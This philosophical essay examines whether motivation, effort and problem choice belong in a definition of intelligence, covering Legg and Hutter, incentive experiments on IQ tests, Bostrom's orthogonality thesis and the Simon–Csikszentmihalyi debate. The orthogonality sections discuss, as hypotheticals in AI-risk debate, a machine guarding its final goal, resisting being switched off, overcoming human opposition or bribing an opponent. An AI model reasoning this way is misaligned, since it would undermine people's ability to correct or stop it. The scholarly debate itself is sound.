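Everyone who plays ARC-AGI-3 has the same goal, and the scoring assumes that they are trying to reach it. Stern excluded feeling and will from intelligence, so he would not have counted either the goal or the effort as part of it. Thurstone included the will to carry a response through. Writers who add motivation to the definition may mean that a solver must have some goal, that it must make an effort, or that it must value some goals above others. These requirements are separate, since a chess program has a goal but needs no willpower to keep searching for a good move and does not evaluate whether chess is worth playing.

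### Having a goal

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and noticed that most involve some kind of success. Success implies an objective, so they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed the definition as a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the agent should always guess one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that keeps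 count will soon switch to guessing two.

The formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

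Infinitely many environments qualify, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests rely on the same assumption. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits all four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents, A and B:

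| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 1.2 | **0.253** | 1.9 | **0.225** |

B collects more reward overall and does better in two of the three environments, but A scores higher because it excels in the simplest one. This result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes any complexity by at most a constant, which they expect to be small. But if another language needed three bits instead of two for the simplest environment, B would win by 0.163 to 0.141. As with Chollet's formula, nobody can compute the full score for a real agent.

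In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment supplies the reward and determines what earns it. They chose this arrangement so that they could give an agent any goal without having to explain it in words.

Legg and Hutter don't even let the agent decide how patient to be. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, and another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much one values later rewards. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then an agent's intelligence would depend on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead let each environment's rewards determine how much later turns count. One of their environments is a playground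 slide, where resting at the bottom for the first two turns earns about 0.05 in total, while climbing on the first turn and sliding down on the second earns 0.25. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. A person who did the same might be stupid or just impatient, but the formula gives the same score in either case.

The definition therefore requires goals, but the agent needs no motives of its own. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and the score depends only on the rewards that follow, whether or not the agent wants anything. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. It scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

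Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that understood every environment perfectly but was indifferent to reward might score no better than one that acted at random, and one that worked to avoid reward would score even lower. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a good reason to use goals when measuring intelligence, but it doesn't show that an agent without a goal lacks intelligence, since people remain intelligent on holiday even when they don't want to get anything done.

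Some psychologists have defined intelligence in a way that requires the solver to have its own goals. Legg and Hutter quote James Drever, who wrote in 1952 that intelligence is present where an animal or person is at least dimly aware that its behaviour is relevant to an objective. They also quote Sternberg's later definition of "successful intelligence" as the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own culture. Sternberg's version makes intelligence depend on ambition, because someone who wants a quiet life may achieve it completely while someone with the same abilities who wants to be a concert pianist fails. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by giving every agent the same goals.

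In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) list motivation as one of four properties that make an agent intelligent, along with predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to treat any pattern as better or worse than another, so it has nothing to aim for until something outside the symbols gives them value.

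However, they write that the ability to create new goals is a human property rather than a requirement of intelligence, and that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent. Their main example is a software agent whose human partner sets it arbitrary goals, such as earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent has to work out everything else, including what to sell and where. Despite the word "motivation", their view is very close to Legg and Hutter's.

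Ma and Narayanan take five published definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's, and argue that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each one. If so, the four properties together are enough for intelligence, but it does not follow that an agent must have every one of them. Requiring a goal is easier to defend using Newell and Simon's account, in which a problem includes a test for solutions. Anything that solves a problem then has a goal in this minimal sense, even if somebody else supplied it, so adding the requirement to a definition based on problem solving changes almost nothing.

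### Wechsler's nonintellective factors

Making an effort is a more substantial requirement. Its best known advocate was David Wechsler, the psychologist whose intelligence tests became standard. He defined intelligence as a person's overall capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with their surroundings. In 1940 he argued that "nonintellective" factors contribute to performance on intelligence tests. When psychologists analysed test scores in terms of a few underlying abilities, those abilities left 30 to 50 per cent of the variance unexplained. Wechsler attributed much of this remainder to drive, energy, impulsiveness and similar traits.

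The leftover variance is weak evidence that drive affects the scores, because it also includes random error and abilities that only one test requires. And if some people try harder on every test, their effort raises all their scores, so most of its effect should appear in the variance the tests share rather than in what is left over. Wechsler may still have been right about drive, but testing the idea requires changing people's motivation and seeing whether their scores change.

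### Paying people to do well

Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, pooled experiments on 46 samples, with 2,008 participants in all. Researchers had randomly chosen some participants to receive money or other material rewards for their performance on an intelligence test. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The average gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards seemed to raise scores by as much as 1.63 standard deviations, or about 24 IQ points.

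If many people take IQ tests without much motivation, the scores measure a mixture of intelligence and motivation, and anyone could raise them just by motivating people. The psychologist Russell Warne makes this point in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025), an article for the test company RIOT IQ.

Duckworth and colleagues retracted the paper in May 2025. One of the studies they had pooled, from 1978, was by Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist who had offered children record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events. A federal investigation found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, and the journal retracted the 1978 study in December 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), when Duckworth and colleagues repeated their analysis without that study, the effect shrank but remained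 statistically significant. However, all four of their checks, compared with only one in 2011, now found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and not those that don't. After correction for this bias, the estimate was 0.16 standard deviations and no longer significant. The retraction also covered the paper's other half, a study of 251 boys that did not depend on Breuning's data.

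Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac had meanwhile run three new randomised experiments, published in 2022, with 1,201 adults in total. Participants took two tests, and some were offered payment for doing better on the second. The effect was not significant in any of the three experiments, and larger payments did not work better than small ones. The combined estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. Its agreement with the corrected figure from the older studies is reassuring because the data were all new. The results are weaker evidence about children, who made up most of the earlier samples and may care less about doing well on a dull test.

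In another part of the same research, a study of 3,007 people, those who reported trying harder also scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.28. This does not show that effort raised their scores, because people who find a test easy may conclude afterwards that they tried hard. *Is trying harder enough*, a later paper by Bates, tested this explanation by asking 393 adults about their effort before and after a short reasoning test. Their scores correlated 0.24 with what they said afterwards but only 0.03 with what they said beforehand.

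Bates then tried to isolate the effect of effort. A group of 500 adults took a test of imagining folded paper, and Bates offered a random half £2 if they could improve on a second version. Bates estimated the effect of effort by dividing the offer's effect on scores by its effect on effort. For example, if the offer raised effort by 0.2 standard deviations and scores by 0.05, each standard deviation of effort would be worth 0.25 standard deviations of score. This assumes that the offer can affect scores only by changing effort. The offer made people intend to try harder, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was only 0.04 and not significant.

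A larger experiment with 1,237 adults gave an estimate of 0.27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62. Bates concludes that effort has little or no effect on cognitive performance and suggests that it does not influence the mind's basic abilities. The interval is too wide to support such a strong conclusion. At its upper end, one standard deviation of extra effort would raise scores by about nine IQ points, almost as much as the effect originally claimed for incentives. It is safer to conclude that modest payments hardly change the scores of adults who have already agreed to take a test.

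### Effort as part of intelligence or a condition for measuring it

All these experiments compare people making an ordinary effort with people making slightly more. They do not show that effort is unimportant, since someone who leaves every answer blank will score zero however clever they are. Similarly, an optician has to turn the lights on to test someone's eyesight, but a brighter room doesn't mean better eyesight. If extra effort adds little beyond a moderate level, it is reasonable to treat effort, like the lighting, as a condition for measuring the ability rather than part of it. Gignac and Szodorai do this when they define intelligence as a *maximal* capacity.

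The case for including effort is stronger for problems that take longer than a test. The paper-folding test lasted three minutes, but mathematicians spent years looking for a faster Fourier transform. Newell, Shaw and Simon listed persistence among the marks of creative thinking, and the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi later treated motivation as central to creativity. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, and people solve the hardest ones only by persisting, then persistence looks like part of the ability.

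The surviving half of the retracted paper gives a reason to keep them apart. Duckworth and colleagues had trained observers watch 15 minutes of video of each of the 251 boys taking an intelligence test and rate how motivated he seemed. They then followed the boys into early adulthood and estimated how much of the variation in four outcomes they could explain by intelligence and how much by the traits behind test motivation:

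| Outcome | IQ score, unadjusted | Intelligence, adjusted for motivation | Traits behind test motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School performance in adolescence | 40.1% | 31.0% | 9.2% |
| Years of education | 15.2% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Employment in adulthood | 5.0% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Criminal convictions by age 26 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

Intelligence predicted school performance much better than motivation did. Motivation was the stronger predictor of employment and convictions, although the study was too small to establish that this difference was real. A psychologist who combined the two into a single score would lose this information. By Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, two separate concepts are better, since each seems to predict something that the other does not.

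The ratings may have the same flaw as people's reports of their own effort. A boy who finds the questions easy probably looks keener than one who is struggling, so some of what the observers took for motivation may have been ability. If so, the adjustment removed too much from intelligence, and the true figures for intelligence lie between the two columns.

Effort is easier to separate from motive in machines than in people. A user can set GPT-6 Astra to reason briefly or at length, and in the Standard harness this setting made a large difference to its score on ARC-AGI-3. The extra computing is comparable to greater effort, but the user decides whether to use it. A definition could require that a solver be able to use extra time well without requiring it to care about the result.

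### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that working hard at a worthless goal would not count against a solver's intelligence. He distinguishes *final* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which are steps towards something else. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

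The argument for the thesis starts from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any end. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. A programmer who reverses the sign of the scores gets a program that searches the same way, looks just as far ahead, and is equally good at losing. Legg and Hutter's formula would give the reversed program a very low score in an environment that rewards winning, because it measures success at goals the environment sets. By Bostrom's definition, an agent's intelligence depends on how well it pursues whatever goal it has.

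Bostrom admits some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend this modest claim and then write as if they had shown that harmful goals are likely. The criticism is fair, because even if a clever agent could want anything, that doesn't tell us what the agents people build will want.

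One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that paperclips are not worth much. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know about value and still go on making paperclips. Hume's view supports Bostrom's position, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

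Bostrom also borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent. Their disagreement may be only about words, since Parfit is talking about rationality and Bostrom about intelligence. It becomes substantive when someone uses "intelligence" in an argument that needs both meanings.

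### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim to have found such an argument. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at virtually everything that matters, and would then be beyond human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. Together they are supposed to show that AI could threaten humanity's existence, because a machine nobody can control might have a goal that is fatal to us.

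Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". Superintelligence extends *general* intelligence, the kind people have, and people can reflect on their goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

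Müller and Cannon think that using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises does not help either. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because a machine that surpasses people at everything should also surpass them at ethical reflection. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the machine becomes dangerous. Programs that play chess and Go far better than any human threaten nobody, because they only compute moves in the game. To be a threat, a Go program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think of all this but never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

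They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who has to keep redefining the problem. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But this example counts against them, because winning the war remains the general's goal and giving up the battle is a means to it. The general is better than the soldier at choosing instrumental goals, which Bostrom's definition of intelligence already covers.

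### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) similarly argues, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises of the argument. Everything a dangerous paperclip-making AI would have to think about, including electricity, human opposition and its own survival, affects how many paperclips it can make. Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal.

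Häggström argues that a superintelligent machine could examine its final goal but would rarely change it. Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips. It therefore chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. Bostrom gives much the same reason for expecting intelligent agents to protect their final goals.

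An agent may still change its final goal if doing so serves the goal it already has. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the other machine will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom mentions another case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

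Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the Go program seems unable to have, such as that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Häggström answers that the program can consider this thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes some statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to believe because they are false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same.

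That answer depends on what "bad" means, as Häggström acknowledges. He admits that most of the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act accordingly, but he doubts that all three are true. An earlier argument was also partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström replied that a machine that changed its mind in this way would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. That assumes agents can have fixed final goals, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Häggström still thinks the argument for AI risk succeeds, because it requires only a real possibility that the moral view is false.

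Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational agent would recognise the moral truths and act on them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. This protects the orthogonality thesis only by making "intelligence" narrower than Müller and Cannon's general intelligence. In Carnap's terms, Bostrom's explication is useful for predicting what a powerful machine would do, but it departs somewhat from ordinary usage, since many people would hesitate to call someone highly intelligent who spent a whole life counting sand.

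In Newell and Simon's account, choosing between two instrumental goals is a problem because the solver can test which one better serves its final goal. Choosing between two final goals is a problem only if there is some further test. If there are moral truths of the kind Häggström doubts, they provide that test, and an agent that could not find the answer would be failing to solve a problem. If there are no such truths, a solver that never questions its final goal has not failed at anything, and a definition based on problem solving gives no reason to consider it less intelligent.

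People rarely have a final goal as clear as making paperclips. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they do not know exactly what those values are, and Häggström leaves open whether people have final goals at all. A student who cannot decide between medicine and music may have to find out what each life is like and which of their current hopes they would still have after living it. Much of that is prediction and learning from experience, which even Bostrom's narrow definition counts as intelligence.

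## Whether choosing a problem is a kind of problem solving

Someone with a settled goal still has to decide which problem to work on. A mathematician who wants to prove important theorems can choose among thousands of open questions, most of which will turn out to be too hard or not very important. Herbert Simon thought that people make this choice the way they solve problems, by searching. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought it took a different kind of thinking, and the two argued about it in print in 1988. If Simon was right, a definition of intelligence as problem-solving ability already covers choosing problems, but if Csikszentmihalyi was right, someone could be excellent at solving problems and still lack an important part of what scientists and artists do.

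### The Logic Theorist's subproblems

Newell, Shaw and Simon noticed the difficulty in their own early work, because they had chosen the Logic Theorist's theorems from *Principia Mathematica* themselves. Liu (1996), a design researcher who tried to reconcile the two sides of the later dispute, quotes their concession that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection". Newell, Shaw and Simon added that the program also had some power of selection, because it created its own subproblems.

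It did this by working backwards. Suppose the program has to prove a statement *q* and already has the theorem "*p* implies *q*". Proving *p* would be enough, so *p* becomes a new problem. Other theorems may offer other ways to prove *q*, and the program has to try them in some order. Nobody told it to prove *p*, which may not be true, so Newell, Shaw and Simon described the program as conjecturing theorems. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the original description of the program, contrasts the program's heuristics with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used.

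The claim is fair but modest. The program tries to prove *p* only because *p* would let it prove *q*, and nothing in the program would lead it to choose *q* over any other theorem in the book. Liu makes the same point about a later program of Simon's, which could find subproblems but could not have started from a falling apple, as Newton supposedly did.

### Simon's playground problem

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) extended the claim from subproblems to problems in general. He argued that science needs no separate theory of discovery, because scientists use the same processes as chess players and people solving puzzles. In his view, scientists mostly use heuristic search, and they search for problems as well as for theories, experiments and instruments.

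Simon explained how people search among problems by imagining someone who is picking wildflowers on a mountain and is distracted by gold shining in the rocks. Similarly, one way to find a problem is to be surprised while working on a different one. Surprise requires an expectation, so what can surprise people depends on what they already know.

Deepak Kulkarni and Simon built this idea into a program called KEKADA, which simulates the research of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the body makes urea. The program predicts the result of each experiment and compares the prediction with the actual result. If the result differs from the prediction, the program's next task is to explain it. Krebs's surprising result was that ornithine, an amino acid, greatly increased the amount of urea that liver tissue made from ammonia.

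Simon's main example came from a course project he did in 1935, as a student at the University of Chicago, on how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. One department maintained the grounds and another employed leaders to organise activities, and they often disagreed about how to divide the money. Simon had learned from economics that they should divide it so that the next dollar for maintenance would do as much good as the next dollar for leaders. He saw no sign that anyone thought about it this way. On reflection he did not see how they could, since nobody knew how to weigh a more attractive playground against better activities.

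This left him with the new problem of how people make decisions when they cannot do what economic theory requires. His first answer was that officials simplify a decision by adopting the goals of their own department. Twenty years later he added *satisficing*, which means accepting a good enough solution instead of looking for the best one. He then added heuristic search as a way to find such solutions. Simon wrote that the problem had lasted him fifty-two years and that he had "never had to find another". It kept leading to subproblems, such as how people choose chess moves or make scientific discoveries.

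The story is good evidence that a problem can come from a contradiction between what someone expects and what they see. Simon had to know the economics to find the officials' behaviour strange, and he could have gone on believing the theory if he had not visited Milwaukee. A program can detect a contradiction like this, although Simon admitted that nobody had worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to repeat his discovery.

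The story explains much less about why Simon chose his problems. The original topic came from his professor, and Simon tells readers not to mind why it was a problem. The later topics are not subproblems in the Logic Theorist's sense. Proving *p* completes the proof of *q*, but explaining how people choose chess moves does not complete an account of human rationality, and many other activities would have served as well. Simon does say why he and Newell picked a set of symbolic logic exercises as one task for their experiments. The task was hard enough to make intelligent people think, it was easy to talk about aloud, and researchers at Yale had already collected data on it. These are judgements about how likely the work was to succeed and how much effort it would take.

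Another of Simon's examples shows that surprise alone does not determine what to work on. Perhaps as early as 1936, he read about a regularity found in both the populations of American cities and word counts. In a book, for example, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Simon found this astonishing but did not explain it until 1954, and he compared it in the meantime to a "recurring itch".

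When Simon returned to the problem, each solution led to another problem. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. These fractions fit the formula 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), where *i* is the number of times a word occurs. Simon then needed a mechanism that would produce the formula, and he found one in which the chance that a word comes next is proportional to how often the author has already used it. He later used similar mechanisms to study the sizes of business firms. His theory explains well how these problems arose. But it does not explain why he left this one for some eighteen years, except that he was busy with others, which was also a choice.

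Scientists can also look for surprises. Around 1965, Simon and Jeffery Paige gave high-school students algebra problems that made no physical sense, such as one whose solution was a board of negative length, and asked them only to write down the equations. Some students translated the words literally, some altered the problem so that it described something possible, and others asked whether there was a contradiction. Simon and Paige had not expected this result, which raised a new question about whether people picture a situation before they put it into symbols.

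### What BACON received

Simon also had programs that rediscovered famous scientific laws. The best known, BACON, looks for a formula that fits a table of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. When a result is the same in every row, the program has found a law. With three imaginary planets, chosen to keep the numbers simple, the search goes like this:

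| Planet | Distance from the sun, *D* | Time for one orbit, *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Outer | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies the ratio by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies these two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the orbital period, which is Kepler's third law.

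Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), a collection of his papers, contains two objections to this demonstration. BACON's programmers gave it data they already knew contained a regularity, along with the means of describing regularities. Somebody had to think of comparing a planet's distance with its orbital period, and to leave out its colour and brightness. Csikszentmihalyi adds that a reasonably bright high-school student with the same information would eventually find the law too, and that nobody would call the student creative.

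Simon had conceded part of this in 1987, when he wrote that a scientist needs data that look as if a formula could have produced them before searching for the formula. He said he had come across such data only once in his life, in the figures on words and cities.

Csikszentmihalyi also compares BACON to a forger who copies a Rembrandt perfectly. The two canvases look the same, but only Rembrandt changed the art of painting. The comparison works for creativity, if creativity means adding something new to a culture, but it works less well for intelligence. A forger has the original to copy from, while BACON had to find the formula, even though its programmers knew it. Someone who had never heard of Kepler and worked out his law alone would show considerable intelligence, even though the law has been known for four centuries.

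He made his general case in *Motivation and Creativity* (1988), which calls it a "mystification" to claim that creative thinking is nothing but the kind of problem solving computers do. According to Liu, the argument has three parts:

- Following Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, Csikszentmihalyi holds that finding the problem is the critical step in science.
- In what the psychologist Jacob Getzels called a discovered problem, the problem, the method and the solution are all unknown at the start.
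- Recognising the solution and proving it to other people are the hardest parts of creative work.

Csikszentmihalyi could also draw on his own study of art students. *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, in The MIT Press Reader, describes how some of them spent much of their time finding and formulating a visual problem.

A solver that does not yet know its problem has no way to test a solution. Vague problems posed the same difficulty for Newell, Shaw and Simon. Liu replies that nobody knows whether Newton had a definite problem before he had his law of gravitation. Newton may have found the problem first, then suitable heuristics, and then the solution. Discovery would then involve solving three smaller problems, and BACON models only the third. This plausibly describes how scientists work, but it does not yet support Simon. Calling the search for a problem "problem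 solving" requires a test for having found a good problem, and Liu does not say what that test is.

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) denied that vague problems need special treatment, arguing that no sharp boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Any problem will look ill structured if the solver works on one thing at a time and keeps drawing on a very large memory. An architect, for example, may start with little more than a budget and a plot of land, and remember the need for a staircase only after deciding on two floors. At each moment the architect faces a fairly definite problem, although nobody could have written out the whole problem at the start. This explains how a vague problem can become clearer during the work, but not how the problem was chosen, because the client had already asked for a house.

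### The exchange of 1988

The journal *New Ideas in Psychology* published Csikszentmihalyi's article with a response by Simon and a rejoinder. According to Csikszentmihalyi, Simon accused him of "glorifying unreason" and maintained that creativity is a normal kind of problem solving. Simon gave the example of Krebs, who had a new academic post and, Simon wrote, had to solve the problem of designing a research programme. One heuristic that helped Krebs was to use his comparative advantage, which was experience with a technique for studying thin slices of living tissue. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin after mould got into a dish of bacteria, used a different heuristic, which was to stay alert for anything that violated his expectations.

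Csikszentmihalyi answered that many academics need a research programme, but not all of them come up with a creative one. Graduate students arrive with about seventeen years of practice in solving problems, yet few of them find an important new problem for a thesis. Thousands of investigators presumably knew as much as Fleming about solving problems, but he was the one who took the trouble to inspect old culture dishes. Csikszentmihalyi suspected that finding problems and solving them require different or even opposite mental strategies, though he admitted there was little hard evidence for this.

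These examples show that good problems are hard to find, but that doesn't make finding them a different kind of process from solving them. Very few people could find a faster Fourier transform either, and finding one is clearly problem solving. The graduate students had mostly practised on exercises with short, known solutions, so many of them would probably also do badly on a difficult research problem someone else had chosen.

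The rejoinder also lists what a computer would have to do before Csikszentmihalyi would call it creative. It would have to develop its own heuristics, transfer structures from one field to another, and rank problems by interest and importance. It would also have to be able to override its programs, refuse any problem, and even switch itself off.

Most of these are abilities, and Simon could have treated each as a goal for a better program. Engineers have since built machines that generate problems for themselves. The demand for refusal is harder to interpret. Turning down half its problems at random would not make a program more intelligent, so the reasons for refusing must be what matters. Csikszentmihalyi's reason is that sound judgement has to respect a hierarchy of goals with survival at the top. He writes that working on a bomb that could destroy the planet is unreasonable, however rational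 each scientific step may be. That objection is about which goals a solver should have, and a program could search extremely well without having those goals.

Csikszentmihalyi's and Simon's positions on the central question are more compatible than the tone of their exchange suggests. Csikszentmihalyi claimed that some results are more creative than others because of how the person formulated the problem, but he did not claim that creativity consists only of finding problems. Simon claimed that formulating a problem uses the same processes as solving it. Both could be right, just as the difference between two chess players may lie in which moves they consider, even though considering moves is part of the search.

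### Scoring the candidates

In Simon's reduction, the candidates are the problems someone could choose. They may come from surprises, earlier solutions, or other people, and the test has to identify which of them is worth taking up.

Suppose a researcher has time for only one of two problems. Solving problem A would be worth 100, in whatever units the researcher uses, but the chance of success is only 1 per cent. Problem B is worth 5 and has a 60 per cent chance. Both cost the same. Multiplying worth by chance gives an expected value of 1 for A and 3 for B, so B is the better choice. Two different changes would reverse it:

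| Case | Problem A | Problem B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100 × 1% = 1 | 5 × 60% = 3 | B |
| A has a 4 per cent chance | 100 × 4% = 4 | 5 × 60% = 3 | A |
| The researcher values A at 400 | 400 × 1% = 4 | 5 × 60% = 3 | A |

Both changes have the same effect on the choice, but they are of different kinds. Someone who believes A has a 4 per cent chance when it has 1 per cent has made a mistake that a better judge of problems would not have made. Someone who values A at 400 may simply care more about it.

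The time each problem takes matters as well as the chance of solving it. If B took four times as long as A, the researcher could try four problems like A in the time that B takes, for a total expected value of 4. To estimate time and chances, the researcher has to know the field, the available methods, and their own strengths, as in Krebs's case.

An intelligent researcher might also look for more information before choosing. Suppose a short preliminary study would show for certain whether the researcher would succeed with A. There is a 1 per cent chance that it would show success, and the researcher would then choose A and gain 100. Otherwise the researcher would choose B, with its expected value of 3. The expected value with the study is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. Choosing B at once has an expected value of 3, so the study is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.97.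 Planning the study is ordinary problem solving, even though its purpose is to choose a problem.

Even the worth of a problem is partly a prediction. Problem A may be worth 100 because its solution would open up five other problems, each worth 20. If a researcher realised that it would open up only two, they should value it at 40, which lowers its expected value to 0.4. But the researcher also needs a reason to value each of those problems at 20. Perhaps solving them would make hospital scans faster, which matters because patients would get treatment sooner. If the researcher keeps asking why each thing matters, the answers eventually stop being predictions.

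### Where the scoring stops

Simon's view seems to face a serious difficulty. If choosing a problem means searching for one that passes a test, somebody has to choose the test. If that choice is also a search, it needs another test, and so on without end. The regress stops only at something the solver values without having worked out that it should, such as the relief of pain or the satisfaction of curiosity. Problem solving therefore cannot explain every part of the choice.

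When a pupil searches for the factors of 91, the search does not produce the test for a factor. That test, which Newell and Simon call the "problem defining test", comes with the problem. If starting from a given test meant that choosing a problem was not problem solving, then factoring would not be problem solving either. Simon's reduction therefore holds on this point. Choosing a problem is problem solving once the solver has some values, just as factoring is once the pupil knows what a factor is.

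The test for a good problem is much harder to use, though. A pupil can check the number 7 in seconds, while the value of a scientific problem may not be clear for decades. Csikszentmihalyi, following the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, points out that Gregor Mendel did his experiments on inheritance in the 1860s, but biologists made them part of the theory of evolution only around 1900. By this account, even Mendel had not seen their importance to that theory. People who choose problems have to rely on rough signs of a value they cannot yet check. Chess players also rely on rough signs when they judge a position many moves before checkmate, but they find out within hours whether they won. A scientist may choose only a few large problems in a lifetime, which makes it hard to learn from the results.

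The different things that people value may also have no common scale. The Milwaukee officials could not say how much maintenance was worth one good activity leader, and a researcher who cares about both curing disease and understanding prime numbers has the same difficulty. Satisficing avoids the need for a common scale. The researcher might require at least a 10 per cent chance of success and a result that colleagues would use, and take the first problem that meets both conditions. A fails because its chance is 1 per cent. If colleagues would use the result of B, the researcher can choose it and stop looking, without comparing it with anything else. The outcome will depend heavily on which problems come up first, as Simon's career depended on a professor's interest in school boards.

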